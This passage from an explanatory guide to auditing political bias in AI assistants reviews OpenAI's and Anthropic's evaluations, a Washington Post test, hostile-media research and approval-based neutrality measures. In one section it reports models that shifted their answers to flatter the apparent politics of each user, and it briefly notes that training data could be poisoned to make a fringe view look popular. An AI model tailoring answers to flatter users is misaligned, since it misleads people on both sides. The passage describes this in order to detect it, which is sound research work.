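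Even the reference answers did not score zero, which OpenAI attributes to its strict instructions. The meaning of a 30 per cent improvement therefore depends on the reference score. If a model's score falls from 0.10 to 0.07 and the reference answers score 0.05, the model has closed 60 per cent of the gap between itself and the best answers OpenAI could write. If the reference answers score 0.01, it has closed only a third. Auditors who use this kind of scale should report the reference score beside the model's.

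The score doesn't show the direction of bias, either. An assistant that inflames angry liberals and angry conservatives equally will get a bad score without leaning to either side. Edwards (2025) argues in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that OpenAI never defines "bias" and is mainly trying to stop certain behaviours, such as amplifying a user's emotional language. He is right that most of the five behaviours on OpenAI's list concern how the assistant talks to people. But asymmetric coverage is slant in the ordinary sense, and the list as a whole is closer to an operational definition than the word "objective" is.

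OpenAI compared its results by the political slant of the question. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted questions, and moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions had the largest effect across model families. This could mean the models echo liberals more readily. It could also mean the charged liberal questions were harder to answer calmly, since OpenAI did not word its questions as mirror images.

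OpenAI estimates that under 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses in real traffic, including non-political ones, show signs of bias. If one response in a hundred is about politics, that means fewer than one political response in a hundred shows signs of bias. The estimate also depends on what score counts as a "sign" of bias, since even an exemplary answer scores above zero.

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, objected that ChatGPT also gives biased answers to neutral questions. One of its two examples was a prompt to name, in one word, the party more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown, and then explain. The question has no emotional wording, as the group says, but it doesn't allow a balanced answer. The example therefore shows which party the model names when it has to choose one, and doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding about ordinary neutral questions.

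### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic compares two answers instead of scoring one. In its November 2025 evaluation, a model received paired prompts from opposite political sides, and a grader judged the two replies on three criteria:

- **Even-handedness:** whether the model helps with both requests, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low.
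- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a reply acknowledges the other side, for example with "however" or "although".
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. These are the results for six models:

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
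| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Anthropic treats the top four as about equal, which is consistent with the margin of error. For a score of 95 per cent on 1,350 pairs, that margin is about 1.2 percentage points if all the pairs are independent, and about 3.5 if the pairs on each topic always get the same result. Llama 4 scored clearly lower and refused most often, at 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for Opus 4.1, 3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and almost zero for Grok.

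These scores depend on how strict the grading standard is. Anthropic points out that hardly any pair would pass if both replies had to use "although" in the same position, while a test that compared only length would miss more persuasive wording in one reply. It chose a standard between these two, so "94 per cent even-handed" means 94 per cent by that standard.

To check the grader, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same replies. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 per cent. Human graders had agreed only 85 per cent of the time in a similar evaluation. But most pairs passed, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. If two graders each pass 90 per cent of pairs, which is close to the average for the six models, they will agree on 82 per cent by chance. Agreement of 92 to 94 per cent then gives a kappa of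 roughly 0.56 to 0.67, about the same as in the news coder example.

Anthropic also compared the graders' overall scores for each model. For even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5's scores had a correlation above 0.99 with Opus 4.1's and of 0.86 with GPT-5's. But there were only six models, and Llama 4 scored far below the rest, so two graders' scores can correlate highly just because both rated Llama 4 the worst.

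An auditor can learn more from the graders' disagreements than from a 92 per cent agreement rate. In an appendix, Anthropic reports that the GPT-5 and Claude graders differed most on Llama 4, so its staff read the answers. GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs in which one reply was polite but evasive, saying only that the issue was complex, or in which one side's essay was clearly better argued. Claude failed both kinds. The two models had the same instructions but gave different weight to the quality of the argument.

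### Scores for later models

Anthropic has repeated the test on newer models in its system cards, the reports it publishes with each release. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, scored within about one percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on even-handedness and refused 4.7 per cent of requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an improvement over Opus 4.8, mostly on requests to argue for a position. In persuasive essays, Opus 4.8 had treated one side more fully or attached disclaimers to only one side more often than Opus 5 did.

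Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the highest of these scores. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent on even-handedness, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5, and the refusal rate fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from requests to write funny political stories or to convince the user of something.

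In a set of 1,350 pairs, those scores correspond to about 23 failures for the new model and 69 for the old one. Each of the nine types of task has 150 pairs. If all 69 failures had been funny stories, the older model would have failed 46 per cent of them and still scored almost 95 per cent overall. An auditor should therefore publish the score for each type of task. With so few failures, the auditor will also learn more from reading them than from the percentage.

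Scores from different system cards are not strictly comparable, so only comparisons within one card are safe. For the Sonnet 5 test, Anthropic changed how it grades replies that appear partly in unusual output formats, which slightly shifted the older models' results. Also, only some of the scores were measured with the system prompt.

Newer Claude models also acknowledge the other side more often. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 much more likely to do so than Opus 4.7, and it puts the rate on its own website at 59.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 75.8 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic counts this as an improvement. It probably is for an open question, but someone who has asked for a persuasive essay may not want the opponents' case in it. An auditor should decide for each type of task whether acknowledging the other side makes an answer better.

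### A pair that passes although both answers are poor

Suppose that one user asks an assistant to argue for raising the minimum wage, and another asks it to argue against. The first gets this reply:

> The minimum wage should rise. Workers deserve fair pay, and past rises have never cost a single job. Higher wages help families and communities. Some people disagree, however.

The second gets this one:

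> The minimum wage should stay where it is. Employers deserve fair costs, and past rises have always destroyed jobs. Lower costs help businesses and communities. Some people disagree, however.

A grader who follows Anthropic's three criteria would find little to fault:

| Criterion | For a rise | Against a rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | 28 words, three reasons, no evidence | 29 words, three reasons, no evidence | Pass |
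| Opposing perspectives | "Some people disagree, however" | "Some people disagree, however" | Both acknowledge the other side |
| Refusals | Complies | Complies | None |

Yet both answers are bad. The claims that past rises never cost a job and that they always destroyed jobs can't both be true. Since the research is mixed, each reply misleads its reader. Neither includes an argument that a committed supporter of its side would be glad to use. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to state each side's case in a way that side would recognise, but comparing the two replies doesn't test this.

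The remedy is to grade the quality of each reply as well as the difference between them. Suppose a grader marks each reply out of 10 and deducts points for false claims. The two replies above might get 2 and 2, while another assistant's might get 8 and 7. Auditors who measured only symmetry would rank the first assistant higher because its gap is zero. They can avoid this mistake by also reporting the lower mark of each pair, which is 2 for the first assistant and 7 for the second.

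### The *Washington Post* test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put more than two dozen political questions to the models behind several chatbots, without asking them to argue for a side (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The questions came from the study in which Hall and colleagues asked Americans to judge answers for slant. The newspaper gave each model standing instructions to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a ninth-grade student. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

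OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. For example, it endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single public health insurer. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers. The Decoder reports that 43 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's answers gave only left-leaning arguments and 57 per cent gave both sides. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

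OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results, and Google said it could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room for context.

The word limit is a weakness because few users set one, and models include both sides much more often when they have more space. The instructions also called the answer an "essay", a form in which writers often argue for one view. The figure of 80 per cent therefore isn't an estimate of what ChatGPT's users normally read. But Gemini fit both sides into 30 words nearly every time, so the limit doesn't make balance impossible. The test also gives some evidence of which arguments a model keeps when it has to leave something out.

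The coding rule itself can misjudge slant. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest. The rule would count an answer that only opposed conquest as left-leaning, although many conservatives oppose it too. It would also count an assistant as balanced if the assistant mentioned both sides in every answer but always recommended the left-wing policy.

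The *Post* asked each question five times and had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, sort the answers. The model agreed with the reporter in 98 per cent of cases. This shows that the rule is easy to apply, but two graders who follow the same faulty rule will make the same mistakes. People from both parties should have confirmed in advance that each position coded as "right" or "left" has real support on that side. The 80 per cent figure also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, because it is based on about 30 questions.

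The *Post*'s results for Claude look much worse than Anthropic's, but the two tests measure different behaviour. An assistant can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still give only one side's arguments when asked an open question. An auditor who wants to measure answers to open questions needs a test like the *Post*'s, but without the word limit and with better-chosen positions.

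### Companies that grade themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose the questions, wrote the instructions, ran the models and published the scores, and both benefit from a good score. Fortune (2025) observed that Anthropic publicised its results while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

Anthropic does not appear to have designed its evaluation simply to make Claude win. Two competitors' models scored higher than Claude on the evaluation's main measure. Anthropic also released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone who doubts the scores can rerun the test with a different grader, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with OpenAI's evaluation.

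A second problem, which openness doesn't solve, is that both companies use the same idea of balance to train and test their models. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for traits such as discussing politics objectively and avoiding strong partisan stances, and uses a system prompt to request the behaviour that the test measures. OpenAI says that it built its evaluation to both test and train its models. A rising score may then mean that a model has become fairer, or that it has learned to produce the features that graders notice, such as a closing "however". The companies can fairly reply that the point of training is to move a model towards a good standard, provided the improvement also appears on questions and grading instructions that the developer has never seen. A buyer should therefore ask for an outside test.

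Outside testers have interests too. The *Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI, although OpenAI's model did worst in its test.

### Graders that share the lean

A language model that leans left may rate a left-leaning answer as neutral. High agreement between models does not rule this out, because models trained on similar text may share the same lean. The lower agreement between people is not necessarily a defect, since an auditor of political neutrality needs to know if conservatives and liberals disagree about which answers are fair.

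In a paired test, it is hard to predict which way a grader's political lean will push the result. A grader that overrates liberal arguments will judge two equally good essays to be unequal, and pass a pair in which the conservative essay is better, which would favour models that lean right. But a grader with the same lean might instead think it natural for a conservative essay to include more warnings, and pass a pair in which only that essay has them, which would favour models that lean left.

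In Budak and colleagues' study, human coders' ratings did not depend on the coders' political party, which is somewhat reassuring. However, it is easier to judge whether an article criticises Republicans than whether an answer presents an argument about abortion fairly.

An auditor can test a grader by planting errors in balanced answers. For example, the auditor could make two copies of each of 100 answers, one without the best conservative argument and one without the best liberal argument. A fair grader should mark down both sets about equally. If it catches 80 of the missing conservative arguments but only 60 of the missing liberal ones, it will be harder on left-leaning assistants than on equally right-leaning ones. The auditor can then revise the grader's instructions or correct for the difference. People of both parties should prepare the copies, since one side's best argument may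 not be obvious to the other. The grader should also not know which company's model wrote an answer, just as the main group of news coders did not know which outlet an article came from.

### When the evidence is lopsided

The even-handedness criterion requires similar strength of evidence on both sides. An honest assistant cannot meet this criterion if one user asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they do not. Budak and colleagues raise the same problem about the press. They expect the facts to favour one party on at least some issues, so reporting that treats both parties alike may leave voters less well informed. *The Media Bias Detector* (2025) adds that false balance is hard to spot because it looks like neutrality, and a grader who only compares two replies is especially likely to miss it.

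OpenAI's instructions partly avoid this, since they penalise asymmetric coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to stay accurate on every topic. Both approaches are reasonable, but they leave the grader to decide which views are legitimate and where consensus exists. These are the judgments that a grader with a political lean is most likely to get wrong.

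It is safer to give the grader the labels for facts and values that the auditor settled before collecting the answers. The grader can then look for equal treatment on contested values and separately check each reply's factual claims against a summary of the evidence. The two replies about vaccines would pass if both said that research has found no link, even though only one user got what they asked for.

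## Asking people on opposing sides to judge the answers

An auditor who writes grading instructions decides in advance what a fair answer looks like. The auditor can instead show the answers to people who disagree about the issue and ask them how fair the answers are. A developer's critics may accept these ratings more readily than a score from the developer's own model. But people's judgments of fairness depend on which side they are on, as psychologists found in research on television news.

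### Why both sides can see hostile bias

In September 1982, Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, and people disagreed about how far Israel was to blame. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same six American network news reports about the massacre, which ran for 36 minutes in total. Sixty-eight of the students were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab, and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings. The students then rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in Israel's favour), with 5 meaning fair.

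The pro-Israeli students gave the reports an average rating of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students gave them 6.7, so each group thought the same reports favoured the other side. People with strong views on an issue tend to see even-handed coverage of it as biased against them, which is known as the hostile media effect.

The two groups also disagreed about what the reports contained. The pro-Arab students thought that 42 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable and 26 per cent unfavourable. The pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16 and 57 per cent. After Vallone and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the groups still disagreed about whether the coverage was fair. A likely reason is that someone who believes nearly all the evidence supports one side will see an evenly divided report as a distortion.

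The effect does not always appear. In pilot studies after the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate specific articles, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of the participants still had strong feelings about the election. Later experiments have found the effect in many settings, though it is usually moderate.

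A rating of slant therefore depends partly on who does the rating. The 95 partisans in the Beirut study gave the coverage an average rating of 4.0, which suggests a bias against Israel. If the sizes of the two groups had been reversed, the average would have been 5.6, which suggests a bias in Israel's favour. With groups of equal size, it would have been 4.8, or nearly fair.

Complaints from both sides do not prove that coverage is fair, because strong partisans may complain even about coverage that leans one way. Vallone and colleagues had no objective measure of fairness and left it to others to judge the coverage. The neutral students' average rating was 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli group's. But Americans who called themselves neutral may have sympathised with Israel more than they realised. The neutral students who knew most about the conflict gave ratings about midway between the two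 groups'.

### How Americans rated 24 models

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Americans then compared pairs of answers to the same question without knowing which models had written them. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 assessments from 10,007 people.

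*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived lean, four times that of Google's, which had the smallest. When the researchers repeated the survey with models released by late summer 2025, Grok got the most left-leaning ratings, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean.

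The hostile media effect would have made Democrats see a lean to the right, so it can't explain why they saw one to the left. Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction, which is stronger evidence than either group's rating alone. The effect may explain why Republicans saw a larger lean than Democrats did. Democrats may also have recognised an answer as their own party's position without thinking it unfair.

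The researchers then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Respondents saw less slant in the new answers, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The new answers used words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance" more often, and some also made a strong case for each side, as a Google model did on the death penalty. An auditor should check whether an instruction like this improves the arguments or only adds cautious words, because either may make readers see less slant.

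Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that respondents were mistaking facts for slant, because the study's questions involve trade-offs between values and people in both parties saw slant on many topics. But they warn that perceived slant is only one criterion among several. Hall told Harrison that people may find a wrong answer neutral or an accurate one slanted. He also accepts that a neutral stance can favour the status quo.

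According to *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that people judged unslanted. Hall takes this as a sign that Americans do not want an assistant that echoes their views. The result is encouraging, but people may also be less inclined to call an answer slanted because they like it.

A slant rating is also a poor measure of an answer's quality. A refusal favours neither party, so it could get a perfect score.

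### Approval by both sides as a definition

Stray defines the neutral answer to a controversial question as the one that opposing sides approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval. A person approves of an answer, in his sense, if they think it fairly represents their view among others, even if it is not the answer they would have written.

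Stray rejects the idea that a neutral assistant must never change anyone's mind. In an experiment he cites, conversations with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. A developer could train a model until this effect disappeared, but the training might work by teaching the model to leave out information that would change a user's mind. If one side has better arguments, people should be able to find them persuasive.

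To illustrate the definition, Stray asked a small Llama model several times whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer concluded that it was not, another that it might be, and a third gave arguments for both positions. Stray expects the third would come closest to maximum equal approval, although he did not survey anyone. Because of the hostile media effect, he thinks even the best possible answer to such a question might get approval from only 20 per cent of each side.

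Stray and colleagues later gave the definition a formal version. Let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the approval scores that the two sides give to answer *y* to prompt *x*. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the least imbalance:

*y*\* = the answer on the frontier that minimises *f*(*s*₁, *s*₂)

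The function *f* measures imbalance and can be the difference |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, the size of the log ratio |log(*s*₁/*s*₂)|, or −min(*s*₁, *s*₂), which favours the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side. In theory, all three pick the same answer if the frontier has no gaps and includes answers that favour each side. The frontier then crosses the line *s*₁ = *s*₂ exactly once, because more approval from one side along it always means less from the other.

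An auditor can't survey people about every possible answer, so can find only the best of those tested. If none of them has exactly equal approval, the choice of best answer may depend on which of the three versions of *f* is used. In the Berkeley study, all three led to nearly the same choices.

### What the Berkeley survey did

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on the 200 Berkeley prompts, with eight answers to each, or 1,600 in total. Five of the eight were the default responses of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and one balanced answer. It produced the balanced answer by condensing the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length and adding a short opening and closing. The "for" paragraph came first in half of the balanced answers. The researchers limited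 answers to about 150 words and turned off the models' extended reasoning.

They recruited 7,434 Americans online. Each person stated a position on four of the 20 issues, then read one randomly chosen answer on each without knowing which model wrote it. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, such as "This AI response is fair", which produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use "I approve of this AI response", with "strongly disagree" counting as 0 and "strongly agree" as 1. This table shows the average approval score from each side, and how often each kind of answer was on the frontier or the best by the maximum-equal-approval rule.

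| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier, share of issues | Maximum equal approval, share of issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
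| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. People who disagreed about the policy could therefore approve of the same answer, although the scores were lower on abortion and healthcare than on hate speech or school vouchers. Answers to charged prompts got lower approval than answers to neutral prompts.

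The averages across issues are more reliable than the results for single issues. Only about 19 people, from both sides combined, rated each of the 1,600 answers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the sides are of equal size, a model's gap between the sides has a margin of error of about 0.02 across all 20 issues, but about 0.09 on a single issue. GPT's average gap of 0.12 is therefore clearly real, while some models may have won on single issues by chance. To measure the gap for one answer to within 0.05, an auditor would need about 280 raters on each side.

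### Choosing between four answers

An auditor choosing between the default answers of Claude, GPT and Grok and the balanced answer, using only their average scores, can start by dropping any answer that both sides score lower than the same alternative. Grok's answer scores 0.60 with conservatives and 0.61 with liberals. The balanced answer scores 0.68 and 0.69, so the auditor can drop Grok's answer. Claude's answer also scores higher than Grok's with both sides.

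The other three answers remain in consideration. Liberals like Claude's answer slightly more than the balanced one and GPT's more still, but conservatives like both less than the balanced one. Switching from any of these three answers to another would leave one side with an answer it likes less.

The auditor then compares the gaps between the sides, which are 0.06 for Claude, 0.12 for GPT and 0.01 for the balanced answer. The auditor chooses the balanced answer because it has the smallest gap, but would choose Claude's if the balanced answer were not included.

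An auditor who looked only at the gap would have rated Grok and the balanced answer as equally neutral, and would have rated an answer that both sides strongly disliked, with scores of 0.10 and 0.10, as better than either. Grok's average also combines leans in opposite directions. Its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

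The balanced answer came from a model that was told to be balanced, while the default answers came from models without that instruction. The comparison shows what a model can achieve when instructed this way, but it doesn't show that GPT is more neutral than Claude in ordinary use.

### What people give up for balance

Conservatives and liberals each approved of the balanced answer about 8 per cent less than the case for their own side. Conservatives' approval was 0.74 for the conservative case and 0.68 for the balanced answer, and liberals' approval was 0.75 for the liberal case and 0.69 for the balanced answer. Approval also correlated strongly with trust in the AI and willingness to use it again, so Stray and colleagues think a balanced product could attract many users, even though a developer might worry about losing them to an assistant that agrees with them.

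Losses were much larger on some issues, including 26 per cent for the conservative side on abortion and 14 per cent for the liberal side on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute such losses to people who object to seeing the other side's case at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer about school vouchers that there were "not two sides of this coin".

That explanation is plausible, but equal length does not guarantee equally good arguments. GPT-5.4 may have cut the best part of the case against abortion when shortening it. An auditor could test this by having committed opponents of abortion write their side's paragraph. If opponents' approval of the answer stayed low, the other side's paragraph would be the likely cause.

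The survey question also matters. Stray originally wanted to ask people whether an answer fairly includes their view, but the main results measure whether they approve of it. Stray and colleagues found that responses to the survey statements correlated and gave similar frontiers. When they used "This AI response is fair", each side's score was, on average, no more than 2 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for the answer that argued only its own side.

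The small drop means that, on average, people found a one-sided answer at least as fair as a balanced one if it favoured their side. A survey of one side therefore can't detect slant in that side's favour, even if the question is about fairness.

### Sorting people by issue instead of by party

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall compared Democrats with Republicans, while Stray and colleagues compared supporters of a policy with its opponents. These two methods often group people differently, since most participants in Stray and colleagues' study took a mixture of liberal and conservative positions on its four issues.

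Stray and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people's answers vary most. The main direction ran from liberal to conservative, and all 20 issues were related to it to some degree. But opinions on labour unions and the death penalty varied mostly in another direction, so being conservative predicted someone's view of unions much less well. Because each person answered only four of the 20 questions, it is uncertain exactly how closely each issue aligns with the main direction.

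Sorting people by party can hide a problem. Suppose an answer about unions scores 0.80 among people who approve of unions and 0.40 among people who disapprove. If 85 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans approve of unions, the answer will score 0.74 among Democrats and 0.56 among Republicans. The gap between the parties is 0.18, less than half the gap of 0.40 between the two sides of the issue.

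Sorting by issue also works in countries without two main parties, but the auditor has to find the right dividing question for every issue.

### Counting the viewpoints that an answer covers

Many disputes have more than two sides. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many of the reasonable views on a question an answer represents. They call the full set of these views the Overton window, a term for the range of opinion that the public accepts. The score for one answer is

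coverage = number of viewpoints represented / number of viewpoints in the window

A model's Overton pluralism score is its average coverage over all the questions. In a weighted version, each viewpoint counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

For example, the researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. Suppose an answer represents only two of them: the view that laws should be stricter, held by 61 per cent of participants, and a mixed view, held by 5 per cent. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, but its weighted coverage is 0.66.

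Poole-Dayan and colleagues had 1,208 Americans each write their opinions on three of 60 questions and vote on other people's statements. A program then identified viewpoints by grouping people who had voted alike. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. A viewpoint counted as represented if the people who held it gave an average rating of at least 4.

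The models scored between 0.35 and 0.42 on coverage. Choosing the best answer for each viewpoint from all eight models would have raised coverage to only 0.69. On the weighted score, all but one of the models did worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question.

These scores are low partly because they require an average rating of 4 out of 5. That is equivalent to 0.75 on the Berkeley scale, where even the balanced answers averaged less than 0.70, although the two surveys asked different questions. The groups were also small. Each question had about 60 raters, divided into seven to ten groups on average, so one or two people could decide whether a viewpoint counted as represented.

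Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with the slant ratings from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, using the seven models and 15 questions that appeared in both studies. Models that people saw as less slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, covered the most viewpoints on these questions but was rated among the most slanted. The two measures clearly capture different things, since a bland centrist answer could seem unslanted and represent almost nobody. But with only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily occur by chance, so it doesn't establish a trade-off.

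Stray and colleagues object that adding viewpoints to an answer never lowers its Overton score. In their approach, an extra viewpoint can lower approval if it annoys people who disagree with it or makes the answer harder to read. Measuring coverage of viewpoints is still useful as a second check. An answer about abortion could get equal approval from both sides while ignoring people who want abortion to be legal only in some circumstances. Those people would show up as a separate group in a study of viewpoints.

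Surveys are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings. When they replaced the human ratings with predictions for one model at a time, the scores still had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the originals. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the political questions rose from 0.23 to 0.33, higher than the human-rated score of any other model except o4-mini. An auditor could use predicted ratings to narrow a list of candidates, but should ask people before announcing a result.

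### Whether approval rewards flattery or vagueness

People prefer answers that agree with them. In the Berkeley study, each side gave its own case about 0.75 and the other side's less than 0.50. Stray and colleagues' rule guards against this by showing both sides the same text, so an answer that flatters one side loses approval from the other.

The rule gives no such protection when an assistant writes a different answer for each user. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested shifted their answers to suit whoever seemed to be asking, and shifted them about eight times as far for a conservative as for a progressive. An assistant that does this could please users on both sides by telling them opposite things. To detect this, an auditor should collect answers from accounts with different apparent politics, then have each side rate the answers that the other side received.

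Vagueness is harder to rule out, because an answer that says only that the issue is complex gives nobody much to object to. Stray and colleagues expect people to disapprove if an answer makes a weak or incomplete case for their side. The written comments give this some support, since 15 per cent of people who strongly disliked a default answer complained that it was generic.

Balanced answers got very low ratings in 4 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for default answers. But among people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 20 per cent found it unclear, twice the share for default answers, and 10 per cent complained of false balance, compared with 6 per cent for default answers. These percentages are rough because only about 150 people strongly disliked a balanced answer and a language model sorted their comments.

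A vague answer can rank first under the maximum-equal-approval rule if all the others are worse. The auditor should therefore include strong alternatives, such as a pair of arguments written by committed advocates. If both sides prefer that pair, the vague answer is no longer on the frontier.

### What readers cannot see

Readers can't object when an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard. Someone who supports a higher minimum wage simply because it seems fair may approve of an answer that omits the best economic evidence for raising it. If the same answer gives the opposing case in full, both sides could approve of it equally even though it is slanted.

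Stray argues that people who value accuracy and completeness will not approve of an answer that lacks important evidence for their side. This holds only if they know the evidence. In the Beirut study, students who considered themselves well informed saw more bias than the others, which suggests that some people do. Vallone and colleagues suggest that these students had more knowledge to compare the coverage with. But the better-informed students were usually also more emotionally involved, so an auditor who recruits only experts may get the raters who are hardest to satisfy.

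One way to detect omissions that raters might miss is to have advocates on each side list their best arguments, then show half of the raters their own side's list before they read the answer. Suppose that supporters of a higher minimum wage give the answer a score of 0.70 without the list and 0.50 with it, while opponents give it 0.70 either way. The answer probably omits something supporters would have wanted, which those without the list didn't notice. If scores drop on both sides, it could just mean that long lists make any short answer seem incomplete.

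### Who counts as a side

Stray and colleagues chose the 20 issues and the two sides of each by hand. They accept that real disputes can have more than two sides, and that people may disagree about which sides should be included. Their rule for choosing sides is based on how many people hold a position, rather than how good its arguments are. In principle, an auditor could use survey data to find the main groups on any issue.

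Stray points out that someone could exploit such a rule by making a fringe position look popular, for example by planting text in a model's training data. An auditor can avoid most of this risk by using a representative survey to count supporters, but an assistant still faces it when it has to identify the sides of a new question by itself.

Equal approval also gives a small group the same influence as a large one. If 90 per cent of people support a policy, the approval of the other 10 per cent counts just as much. Stray and colleagues defend this as fair to minorities, and argue that people would choose such a rule if they did not know which side they would be on.

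A more serious criticism is that treating a powerful group and an oppressed one equally can preserve the injustice between them. Stray and colleagues give three replies: the less powerful side is often a minority, which gains from being given equal weight; favouring either side would drive the other to a different source of information; and people often disagree about which side has more power. The last reply is the strongest, because an auditor who tried to compensate for power would first have to settle that disagreement. The replies justify equal approval as a default, but they don't show that it is fair in every conflict. Stray and colleagues also accept that one side's approval should sometimes count for more.

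They also address the worry that including a repugnant view will spread it. They think excluding the view may do more harm if enough people hold it to create a real controversy, because people shut out of democratic politics are likely to attack it. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to imminent violence.

### Why the rule is unsafe for questions of fact

All 20 issues in the Berkeley study are questions about policy and values. Stray and colleagues respond to critics of this choice by saying that most real controversies involve values. They still expect maximum equal approval to favour accurate answers, because each side will object to the other's misleading claims, but they describe this as a hypothesis for future research.

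The hypothesis could fail whenever one side believes something false. Suppose that users ask whether fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, and that an auditor tests two answers with these invented scores:

| Answer | People who believe fraud decided it | People who do not |
|---|---|---|
| "No. Courts and recounts found no fraud large enough to change the result." | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| "This remains disputed, and there are serious arguments on both sides." | 0.55 | 0.50 |

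Both answers are on the frontier, because one side prefers the accurate answer and the other side prefers the evasive one. The accurate answer has a gap of 0.70 and the evasive answer has a gap of 0.05, so the rule selects the evasive answer. The other two measures of imbalance give the same result.

An auditor should check each answer's factual claims against the evidence before surveying people, and remove any answer that fails. The auditor can then use the survey to choose between accurate answers. People may still rate an accurate answer lower because it includes a fact they dislike, so the auditor should ask which sentence they objected to. If most objections from one side concern a well-supported fact, the gap in approval between the two sides is not a reason to change the answer.

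## Testing the measures against each other and stating the result

An auditor may score an assistant's sources, wording and balance, survey people about its answers, and get results that disagree. Before trusting any of these results, the auditor should test whether each measure detects slant when it is present without also registering it when it is absent.

### Checks on a single measure

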